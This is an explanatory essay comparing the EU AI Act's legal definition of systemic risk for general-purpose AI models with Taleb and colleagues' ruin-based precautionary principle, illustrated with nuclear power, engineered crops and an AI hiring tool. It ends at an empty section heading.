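# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act compared with ruin-based systemic risk

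## What the AI Act and the ruin literature each mean by systemic risk

People now use "systemic risk" in two senses when they discuss artificial intelligence. In the European Union's AI Act, it names a legal class of general-purpose AI models whose developers have stricter duties than the developers of other models. In the work of Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability and risk, and his co-authors, systemic harm is harm that can spread through a connected system and permanently destroy all of it. Both senses have roots in the study of banking crises, so they are easy to confuse. But the legal class can include models that nobody expects to destroy anything, and it can leave out technologies that raise the question of ruin.

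### Models and systems in the AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The current text includes the changes they made in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026. The legislators said the Omnibus was needed because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus did not change the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up comparison of the old and new wording, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

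The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The reason is partly historical. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems and sorted them by use into tiers, from prohibited practices down to uses with few or no duties. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model could do many things that no one had listed in advance. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how negotiators then turned to the models themselves, and how "systemic risk" entered the text late in drafting.

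The Act treats a model as a component and a system as a finished product or service that contains one or more models and is put to some use. Suppose an insurer licenses a language model and builds a claims helpdesk on it. The helpdesk is the AI system, and the insurer is a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a firm that integrates a model into its own system. The same model may also be part of a tutoring app and a tool for drafting contracts. The use tiers apply to each of these three systems separately, while the label "systemic risk" applies to the model they share.

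Carey considers this division a blind spot. A large-scale harm may occur in a system, but the systemic-risk label applies only to models, and a system is not closely overseen unless its use falls into one of the high-risk categories that legislators fixed in advance. The seriousness of the gap depends on how well the model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) can foresee what other firms will build. The provider can perhaps foresee a good deal about the helpdesk, but very little about a product that nobody has thought of yet.

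### The legal definition

The Act's meaning of systemic risk depends mainly on three consecutive definitions in *Article 3*, the definitions page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth, without reference to danger. The model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies however the provider distributes the model, but it exempts models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market.

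Article 3(64) then defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a relative standard. A model that meets it this year may fall behind next year without becoming any less harmful, simply because other companies have built stronger ones. (In practice the Act presumes such capabilities above a certain amount of training compute.)

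Article 3(65), on systemic risk itself, builds on the other two and has three elements:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because the models have, or could foreseeably have, negative effects on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society in general.
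- It must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The Act's requirement that systemic risk be linked to high-impact capabilities has drawn the most criticism. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) ask why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since many kinds of models produce it. They fear that the law will miss small models embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anyone has integrated into other systems.

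The European Commission reads systemic risk more loosely than Article 3(65) defines it. In its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it says that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps). Other parts of the law support this reading. Under the classification rule, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission may also designate a model with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the top models. The preamble, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact through reach as alternatives. But recitals guide interpretation and do not bind as articles do, so the tension remains. Reach cannot replace capability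 on the strict wording of Article 3(65), yet the classification rule allows a model to be designated because of its impact.

The element on market impact joins reach and negative effects with "or", so reach alone satisfies it. Read literally, this is odd, since a model may have a large impact on a market because many firms use it and like it. The definition still involves harm because a systemic risk must be a "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

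The remaining element is propagation. The value chain runs from the provider of a model through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products, and a flaw in the model can pass down to every one of those products. The wording requires no more than this, so a failure in one product need not cause a failure in another, and no system has to break down. The legislators came closest to such a requirement in the preamble, where the European Commission's *Recital 110* ends a long list of dangers with the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction" whose effects could extend "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That is the stated limit of even the worst danger on the list. The same recital describes systemic risk as increasing with both capability and reach.

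### The phrase in finance

The term "systemic risk" is older than the AI Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the idea gained prominence after the Great Depression, took firm shape in the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s, and entered policy most notably with the Lamfalussy report of 1990. A committee set up by the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries produced that report, the *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. The report had a narrow subject. Under a netting scheme, banks that owe each other many payments add them up and settle only the difference. This greatly reduces the amount of money in transit, but it also ties the participants together, because if one bank cannot pay its net amount, another that was counting on the money may be unable to pay too. Promoters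 of cross-border and multi-currency schemes wanted to know what central banks thought of them, and the governors asked the committee to work out the policy implications.

Later writers most often quote George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The rest of their sentence, quoted by Carey, adds that a symptom of such breakdowns is that most or all of the parts move together. EU law adopted a similar idea after the 2008 crash. The 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Under either definition, one bank's failure is not a systemic event if the rest of the banking system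 keeps working.

The term "systemic risk" was already unclear in finance before AI law adopted it. Hacker and colleagues call it well defined there, but Kaufman and Scott wrote at the start of *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (2003) that it "is not clearly defined". Some years later, *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a review of the research that followed, still found it "vague and amorphous". Economists could agree that the whole system had to be in danger, but the term was hard to apply because they had no way to tell in advance which firm's failure would endanger the system.

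Economists also differ over how a system breaks down. *Does Bank Regulation Retard or Contribute to Systemic Risk?* distinguishes several routes, including a large outside shock and a chain reaction that starts when one or a few major banks fail. The place of outside shocks in the financial literature weakens Carey's contrast between financial systemic risk as internal to the system and the AI Act's version as also coming from a model's contact with the society around it. A firmer difference is that economists can name the system that might break down, while Article 3(65) mentions only a market that the model affects and a society that may suffer. Hacker and colleagues report that other scholars similarly see the "systemic risk" label as precaution under uncertainty rather than a response to an identified threat to a particular system's stability.

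### Systemic harm as ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb et al., 2014) also uses "systemic" for harm that threatens a whole system, but requires that the harm be irreversible. It reserves the word for harm that propagates and ends in widespread, irreversible damage, as opposed to harm that stays where it happens. Ruin is a loss from which whoever suffers it cannot recover, as when a gambler loses his entire fortune or a species goes extinct. Taleb and his co-authors are concerned with the ruin of humanity or of life on the planet. They reject cost-benefit analysis for harm of that kind because a loss that lasts forever is in effect infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every possible gain. This conflicts with the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, which they think fails for ruin. Their test for ruin is whether a harm can spread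 to the whole system, is fat-tailed (so that the largest single event dominates the total) and is irreversible. The paper discusses nuclear power and genetically modified organisms but no AI case, so anyone who applies the test to AI is making their own judgement.

The legal text differs most from the ruin literature on irreversibility. Article 3 uses the word "irreversible" in its definition of a "serious incident", which covers, among other things, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but not in its definition of systemic risk. A model that spreads a harm across the whole Union might therefore pose a systemic risk in law even if engineers could repair the harm in a week. Taleb and his co-authors would leave such a harm to ordinary risk management.

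### Reach and contagion

Both literatures use the word "propagate", which covers two different processes. One is reach, meaning how many users, businesses or products depend on the same thing. If a carmaker fits the same faulty brake hose to a million cars, accidents may follow all over the continent, but one car's burst hose doesn't cause the next car's hose to burst. The other process is contagion, in which one failure causes further failures. For example, a car with good brakes stops suddenly in fog on a motorway, the car behind runs into it, a lorry swerves and blocks another lane, and soon forty vehicles are in the pile-up.

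Reach and contagion also differ in their arithmetic. If there are N copies of a defective part, each fails with probability p and each failure does harm c, then the expected harm is N × p × c. The total cannot exceed N × c, though that limit may be very high. With contagion, the harm depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, the chain tends to die out, and one initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − R) failures in all, which is two if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until there is nothing left for it to reach, and it may harm people who never bought the product. A small change in how tightly the parts are connected can therefore greatly change the total harm, which is hard to see from a record of quiet years.

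*Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* (Kaufman, 1996) describes a widespread belief that bank failures spread "in domino fashion" and bring down solvent banks along with insolvent ones. Taleb and his co-authors use the crash of 2008 as their example of a cascade. In their account, financial firms had become increasingly dependent on one another, and decades of apparent calm hid how far a local shock could now spread. But the financial system survived 2008, at great cost, which shows that contagion can do vast damage without causing ruin.

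Failures can happen at the same time without contagion. If all the faulty hoses split in the first hard frost, the accidents happen on the same morning and the parts of the system "move together", which is the symptom Kaufman and Scott describe, but the accidents share a cause and none of them causes another. This pattern is common in software because a provider can change every copy at once. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with a bias that reappears in hiring, lending and content moderation. They describe the errors as propagating and class the case as systemic because distortion on that scale threatens whole institutions. They may well be right about the stakes, but the mechanism they describe is reach rather than contagion, since the lender's unfair refusals do not cause the employer's.

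Reach can also make contagion possible. Hacker and colleagues mention financial institutions whose models, trained on similar data, behave like a herd when markets are under stress. If several of these models recommend selling on the same day, they are at first responding to a shared cause. But once the sales push prices down and the lower prices lead other models to sell, each sale helps cause the next, and the losses spread to investors who use no AI. Detecting this second process requires knowing how a sale by one firm changes what the others do, not just how many firms rely on the same model.

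## Nuclear power and engineered crops: how the ruin test sorts technologies

The precautionary principle has long allowed governments to restrict an activity they suspect is harmful before anyone has proved that it is. The EU treaties base environmental policy on this principle. Critics of its stricter versions complain that they could justify banning almost anything. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) offer the ruin test as an answer to that complaint. The test is meant to specify when precaution should decide a question and when officials should weigh costs against benefits instead. They apply it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops and reach different conclusions about the two.

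### How the test works

The ruin test starts from whether recovery from a loss is possible. Taleb and colleagues borrow the term "ruin" from probability theory and insurance, where it describes a process with an absorbing barrier, a state it can enter but never leave. A gambler who runs out of money, for example, can't place another bet, however good the odds. Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for collective ruin, so it doesn't cover a farmer who bets his own farm, which is a private risk.

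The next step is to find out whether the harm would stay where it starts. According to the paper, scientists can often tell by examining how the parts of a system connect, even if nobody can say exactly what would go wrong or how likely it is. Forest fires can be enormous, for example, but rivers, deserts and oceans keep any one of them from crossing the globe. Diseases and invasive species can cross the same barriers on ships and aircraft. The test therefore requires knowledge of the routes along which damage could travel, but little of the data on past frequencies and losses that an insurer would ask for.

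Then comes the shape of the losses. In a thin-tailed domain, many small events make up the total and no single one matters much. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one very heavy passenger hardly changes the load of a full aircraft. In a fat-tailed domain, one event can outweigh a vast number of others, as one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. The authors draw the line between the two at the class of subexponential distributions, which satisfy this condition:

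[1 − F₂(x)] / [1 − F(x)] → 2 as x → ∞

Here 1 − F(x) is the probability that one loss exceeds x, and 1 − F₂(x) is the probability that two independent losses add up to more than x. When x is very large, two losses together are about twice as likely to exceed it as one loss alone, as we would expect if either the first or the second loss accounts for nearly all of the total. For the exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the ratio is 1 + x when the average loss is 1. It is 21 at x = 20 and keeps growing with x, because two moderately large losses can add up to more than x in many ways.

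The definition covers only extreme totals. When the mathematician Adam Merberg challenged it on his blog, Taleb's group replied in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* that they meant losses beyond some large x, and that a loss on that scale is more likely to come from one huge event than from a sum of ordinary ones. The largest loss need not dominate every year's total. The formula is also difficult to apply to ruin, because it presupposes losses without an upper limit, whereas a count of deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive. The fat tail therefore comes partly from how the group values extinction. It holds that the harm goes to infinity as destruction approaches 100 per cent, because a whole future disappears along with the system.

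Taleb and colleagues combine the two distinctions in a table of four quadrants:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, but with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, but with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

The table has no row or column for irreversibility, so the 2008 crash would fall in the bottom right-hand cell even though the financial system recovered. Only the paper's definition of ruin excludes such a case.

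When a technology does belong in that cell, the burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the proposer. In a system that acts on evidence of harm, a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. Under the authors' principle, the proposer has to show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe, and a clean record is not enough. Waiting for evidence works when harm is recoverable, because people can learn from the first accident and prevent the second, but nobody is left to learn after ruin. The authors accept either building barriers that keep failures local or meticulously validating an action for its global effects before anyone takes it. They would rather remove the cause of a threat than counter it with a new intervention, which they distrust because it may bring systemic risks of its own.

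### Repeated exposure and its limit

A very small risk of ruin may still look worth taking. Taleb and colleagues reply that whoever accepts it once, and survives, will have the same reason to accept it again. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, independently of the others, the probability of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability of ruin somewhere along the way is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The authors' example of an individually small risk is one in ten thousand, which gives:

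| Number of exposures | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

After 50,000 exposures, survival would be very unlikely, even though nobody accepted a risk greater than one in ten thousand at any one exposure. *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham's short popular version of the argument, calls ruin "a statistical certainty" if people keep repeating the action that risks it.

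But this holds only if p does not shrink too fast. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probability of ruin at each exposure for a system that has survived until then. The probability of surviving forever is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero whenever every p is below 1 and the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Suppose the first exposure carries a risk of one in ten thousand and engineers halve the risk with each later exposure. The sum is then two in ten thousand, so the chance that ruin ever comes is at most 0.02%.

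If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of its first value and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. It could still take extremely long, since the chance of ruin would be only about 0.3% after a trillion exposures. Taleb and colleagues list "convergent" probabilities among the marks of ordinary risk and "divergent" ones among the marks of ruin. They may be alluding to whether this sum is finite, but they do not work out the condition. Their advice to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable holds only if the sum diverges and there are a great many exposures.

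It is also unclear what counts as an exposure. Ten thousand exposures would take ten thousand years if each newly approved crop counts as one and a country approves one a year, but only a single season if every planted field counts. The argument is more convincing against a general policy of accepting small risks of ruin than as a forecast for any one technology. A society that accepts fifty unrelated one-in-ten-thousand risks of ruin every year has a 63% chance of ruin within two centuries, even if it never takes the same risk twice.

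### Nuclear power by scale, crops by kind

Taleb and colleagues leave nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis as long as nuclear power is not used too much. Scientists have studied meltdowns, radiation and waste extensively, and local use can cause large damage, but the damage would be far from global. So officials can weigh the risks against the benefits, provided they do so carefully and the public has reason to trust them.

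The authors' account of fragility explains why quantity matters. Anything that can break suffers more than proportionally as a shock grows, so that a fall from ten metres does more than ten times the damage of a fall from one. By the same reasoning, a little of a pollutant does less than its share of the harm that a great deal of it would do. In large quantities, the authors would worry about some unseen risk and apply the principle to nuclear power as well. They name no number of reactors at which this happens, and leave it to analysts to find the point where the threats stop being local. (Taleb disclosed in the paper that an American association of nuclear operators had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011, after the Fukushima accident.)

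In *Why Nassim Taleb’s anti-GMO position is nonsense*, a 2019 Daily Maverick opinion column defending engineered crops, Ivo Vegter omits the condition about large quantities and reports that the principle is not warranted for nuclear power. Read and Burnham are closer to the original when they write that the principle can stop "certainly GMOs [genetically modified organisms] and possibly nuclear power".

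Taleb and colleagues place engineered crops as a class "squarely" under the precautionary principle, with no exemption for small amounts. They give two reasons, one ecological and one about health. Modified plants can spread beyond the fields where farmers sow them and cross with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two, so a mistake would be both system-wide and irreversible. Corn goes into so much processed food, as syrup, oil, starch and meal, that a change to it affects nearly everyone, and by 2014 almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified. Growing a single crop over vast areas adds to the danger. Taleb and colleagues exempt ordinary plant breeding because it works slowly and locally, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads far. They do not identify a particular catastrophe, and by their reasoning they do not need to, because the ecological connections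 are enough to make the risk systemic.

The difference arises mainly because crops reproduce. Reactors do not, so a government can control how many exist by limiting permits. *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* explains that crops are a good illustration partly "because they multiply". Once something multiplies in the wild, a small quantity may grow into a large one, and a limit on quantity no longer protects anybody. The test therefore sorts nuclear power by scale and engineered crops by kind, and anyone who extends it to another technology, including AI, first has to decide which treatment fits.

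The ecological argument supports this verdict better than the health argument does. A harmful protein in corn would hurt the people who ate it but wouldn't spread from one person to another, so the scale of the harm would depend on how many people ate the corn. Yet Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccines, which also reach enormous numbers of people, because they see no systemic risk in them, and they exempt antibiotics if the scale remains local. They might reply that a health service can stop a vaccination campaign while nobody can recall a gene from wild plants, but that is the ecological argument again. The health argument adds little unless wide reach is enough to make a risk systemic, in which case the principle should cover vaccines as well as crops.

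Critics also doubt that engineered crops form a class. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), an article on a website that campaigns for biotechnology, makes that objection in its title. Taleb's group dislikes the label too, but for the opposite reason. On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, they say that by "GMOs" they mean transgenics, organisms made by a gene transfer process that they place in its own risk class, and they complain that the usual name groups these with milder changes.

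Vegter disputes the distinction between genetic engineering and conventional breeding. He writes that engineers usually change a single gene whose purpose they know, while conventional breeding changes many genes at random. If he is right, singling out engineered crops misses the biggest genetic changes. The ruin argument relies more on speed, because in nature no mutated organism immediately becomes a large fraction of its species, whereas an engineered one can. But how fast a crop spreads depends as much on how seed companies and farmers deploy it as on how engineers made it, so a slow release in a few places would deserve a milder verdict than engineered crops as a class.

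The group's conclusion about engineered crops has had some influence outside universities. Read and Burnham report that the Philippine Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle when it ruled against genetically modified crops, and that defenders of the ruling prominently cited the group's work.

### The argument from infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that applies even to a single exposure to a risk. They measure harm by adding up the level of destruction over the time it lasts. The total is finite for damage that a city repairs in five years but infinite for damage that lasts forever. Since they take benefits to be finite, even a tiny chance of infinite loss then outweighs any benefit.

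The trouble is that infinity defeats every comparison, including the ones that the authors want to make. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft paper about climate policy, sets out the problem, which philosophers know from Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. If a climate catastrophe would cost infinity, then continuing high emissions has an infinite expected cost. But cutting emissions has one too, because there is some chance, however remote, that the cuts would lead to a worldwide depression, militarist governments and a nuclear war. (Rendall takes this example from the philosopher Neil Manson.)

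The same would hold for crops, since a ban might also end in ruin through some unlikely chain of hunger and war. If one policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin and another has a one-in-a-billion chance, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses gives no reason to prefer the safer one. It is also unclear why benefits must be finite. By the same reasoning, a technology that stopped a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone would have an infinite benefit.

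Taleb's group rejects the comparison with Pascal, and the paper does include a way to exclude far-fetched chains of events. Some risks, Taleb and colleagues write, are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day over three billion years. They give the same answer to the fear that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth. (The long record is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody could observe a record that ended in extinction.) The exemption is sensible, but rounding tiny probabilities down to zero conflicts with the claim that ruin is an infinite harm. A probability that is practically zero is still above zero, and Taleb and colleagues say that even a slight uncertainty about a probability of zero produces infinities.

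Rendall avoids the problem by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss. If the loss is L, the expected loss is p × L, so the probability matters again, and a one-in-a-thousand risk is a million times worse than a one-in-a-billion risk. Strict precaution is still possible, because a large enough L justifies great expense even when p is small. Rendall thinks governments should simply rule out apocalyptic gambles without calculating the expected loss each time. But he restricts that rule to a small number of threats, such as climate change and nuclear war, where there is good reason to think one course of action is more dangerous than the other. To add engineered crops to that list, their opponents would need evidence of how the catastrophe could happen, which the argument from infinite loss did not require.

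### Paralysis and Russian roulette

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to the precautionary principle eleven years before the ruin paper. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version, which demands regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, "leads in no direction at all". A country that gives up nuclear power may burn coal instead, which has its own dangers, including global warming, so the principle would forbid both. Sunstein did not object to weaker versions. He called the European Commission's guidelines of 2000 generally sensible, partly because they told officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Taleb and his co-authors reject that comparison for risks of ruin.

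Taleb and colleagues call the objection that precaution forbids everything the paralysis fallacy, and they answer it well. People cross the road every day despite the danger, but they do so knowingly, and one pedestrian's fatal mistake does not cause others to step in front of cars. Road deaths are thin-tailed across a population and nowhere near ruin, so the precautionary principle does not apply to them or to most of life.

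The ruin test does not help when every option carries a risk of ruin. Taleb's group urges precaution about the climate, arguing that doubt about climate models makes the worst outcomes more likely as well as the best. If coal threatens the climate, and the precautionary principle also covers nuclear power in large quantities, a country that needs a great deal of electricity may not be permitted to get it from either. Taleb's group prefers to remove the causes of a threat, which suggests using less of both. Read and Burnham add that the principle can prompt further research or favour one technology over another. But choosing between two possible sources of ruin means judging which is more likely to cause it, and Taleb's group designed the test to avoid that judgement. Regulators cannot simply borrow a rule from elsewhere, either. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein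 (2024) says that the essay's last paragraphs might be considered a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

The physicist David Deutsch calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism", meaning the avoidance of everything not known to be safe. Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, applies this criticism to the ruin test. He argues that precaution assumes existing knowledge is good enough to keep people alive. But that knowledge is full of errors, any of which might destroy civilisation, and people can correct them only by learning more. Forrester's example is the Black Death, which evolved naturally and killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population. Learning to manipulate genes might help to stop the next such disease.

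The Black Death was not ruin in the authors' sense, since Europe recovered. Still, the repetition formula can express Deutsch and Forrester's point. Suppose humanity faces a background risk of ruin of one in ten thousand a year. Its chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 37%. Now suppose a new technology carries a one-off risk of ruin of one in ten thousand when introduced, but halves the background risk from then on. The chance of survival rises to about 61%, yet a rule against every genuine risk of ruin would forbid the technology. The authors could fairly reply that nobody knows such figures in advance and that interventions in complex systems nearly always have unforeseen effects. That reply is strong when people barely understand a technology, but it weakens as they learn more.

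Taleb and colleagues use Russian roulette to answer two arguments for engineered crops. They say that promoting the crops as a way to reduce hunger is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger mainly on bad economic and agricultural policy, such as America's use of over 40% of its corn crop to make ethanol. They also reject the argument that the crops have caused no disasters so far, because a player who has pulled the trigger and lived has not shown the game to be safe. This second reply is statistically sound. Twenty harmless years, taken alone, are compatible at 95% confidence with a yearly risk as high as 14%, and it would take about 30,000 such years to bring that limit down to one in ten thousand.

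Vegter rejects the comparison: "There is no gun. There is no bullet." He argues that very few crops can spread uncontrollably, because breeders select them for large-scale farming and not for survival in the wild. He accepts that engineered traits can contaminate the environment and that this poses some risk, but sees no reason to think it could end in catastrophe. He also calls the burden of proof impossible to meet, since no number of white swans can prove that no black swan exists. He likens the principle to imprisoning suspects until they prove their innocence.

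*Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* lets proposers defend a technology by showing that it has thin tails or no systemic effects. They do not have to show that it could do no harm of any kind, which would be impossible. A seed company, for example, would have to prove that a mistake would stay local, not that there would be no mistake. Vegter's claim that crops do not spread is a defence of this kind, though he mostly asserts it rather than documenting it.

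The two sides also disagree about who is competent to judge such a claim. When biologists ask risk analysts for their credentials in biology, Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's outlook, liked the point in a blog post (Gelman, 2015). The comparison is fair for long runs of bets on a wheel with known odds, but deciding which quadrant a modified crop belongs in requires biology. Someone must first establish whether the plant can survive outside the field, cross with a wild relative and pass on its new trait.

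## Software that screens job applicants: how the Act sorts AI by its use

A program's place in the AI Act's use tiers depends on what its provider offers it for, so classifying it mostly takes a careful reading of brochures and manuals, whereas placing a modified crop in the ruin test's table takes a biologist. Suppose a software firm licenses a language model and builds a hiring tool on it. The tool compares each CV with the job description, then gives the employer a score for every applicant and a shortlist. The firm is the provider of this AI system, and each employer that buys it is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system in its work.

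### The hiring tool in each tier

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's overview of the law lists nine, including social scoring and, from December 2026, the generation of intimate imagery without consent. Ranking CVs is not among them, but an extra feature could make the tool illegal. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces to recruitment, so the ban would apply if the firm added video interviews and the program inferred from applicants' faces whether they were nervous. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces, so the ban would not cover a program that guessed at nervousness from the wording of a cover letter.

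High-risk systems form the tier below the prohibitions. The European Commission's *Article 6* classifies AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The second is AI with a use listed in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The hiring tool is on that list, under systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, keep the systems accurate and design them so that people can oversee them.

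Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if its part in a decision is minor. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for odd patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, treats software as exempt if it schedules interviews, acknowledges applications by email or checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register. A provider that claims an exemption assesses its own system but must document its reasons in case a regulator asks for them.

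The ranking tool does not qualify for an exemption from the high-risk tier, because its scores strongly influence whom the employer interviews. It also profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, and a listed system that does this is always high-risk. The software firm cannot leave the tier by having a recruiter approve every shortlist. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and does not change their class. Under the same guidelines, officials assess linked modules together, so the firm cannot split the ranking into small steps and call each one procedural.

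In the Commission's examples, a program's classification can depend on who receives its output. A program that compares a CV with a vacancy is high-risk if it scores the match for an employer. It falls outside the list of high-risk uses if only the candidate sees the comparison and uses it to improve her CV, even though the model and the documents may be the same.

The transparency duties in Article 50 can apply in addition to the high-risk rules. The Brussels Times reports that from 2 August 2026 users must be told that a chatbot is not human, and deepfakes must be labelled. If a hiring tool includes a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, applicants must be told that it is AI. Article 50 does not cover CV scoring, because applicants never interact with the program that scores the CVs.

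Now suppose another firm builds a spam filter on the same language model. The filter also reads text from strangers, scores it and hides whatever scores badly. But filtering email is neither a prohibited practice nor a listed use, and the filter doesn't converse with anyone or produce content. The use tiers leave its provider with almost nothing to do beyond a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, which the European Parliament and Council loosened in the Omnibus. (The language model's own provider has separate duties that don't depend on either product.)

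A spam filter may keep someone from getting a job by sending their application to the junk folder. Under the wording of Annex III, this does not make the filter high-risk as long as the provider sells it for clearing inboxes and not for sorting applicants.

| Product that uses the same model | Treatment under the use tiers |
|---|---|
| Infers emotions from faces in video interviews | Prohibited |
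| Ranks applicants for an employer | High-risk |
| Schedules interviews | On the high-risk list, but exempt |
| Answers applicants' questions as a chatbot | Must identify itself as AI |
| Filters spam | No specific duties |

The tiers take effect at different times. Most of the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk uses on the Annex III list, including hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research service notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. Until December 2027, an employer may use a ranking tool that meets none of the Act's high-risk requirements, though laws on discrimination and data protection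 already apply to it.

### Intended purpose and risk

A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, and in its draft guidelines the European Commission tries to stop providers from using them to choose their own tier. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, officials will treat those uses as intended. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a recruiter using the system.

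Read strictly, this would put many general office assistants in the high-risk tier. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may still change them. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a page by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

A customer can also change a system's purpose. If the provider of an office assistant clearly rules out its use in recruitment, and an employer sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the employer has turned it into a high-risk system and may take on the duties of a provider.

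The tiers rely on the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. EU product-safety law uses nearly the same words, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reproduces. The definition works well for ordinary products. If one toaster gives a fatal shock to one user in a million and another gives a small burn to one in a thousand, an engineer can weigh how bad each injury is against how often it happens. The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity, but the simplest way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

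But the provider of a hiring tool does not make this calculation to find the tool's tier, because the legislators made a rough judgement in advance for each category of use. The European Commission says in the draft guidelines that the exemptions involve no separate assessment of how much risk a particular system poses. A bad tool that a bakery uses to choose a Saturday assistant is therefore in the same tier as an excellent one that screens a million people a year.

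When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must take account under Article 7 of how many people a system could harm and how easily the outcome could be reversed. An outcome that damages a person's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Article 7 therefore covers harm that one person can't undo, while the ruin test is about harm that a whole society or ecosystem can't undo.

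### The ruin test applied to hiring

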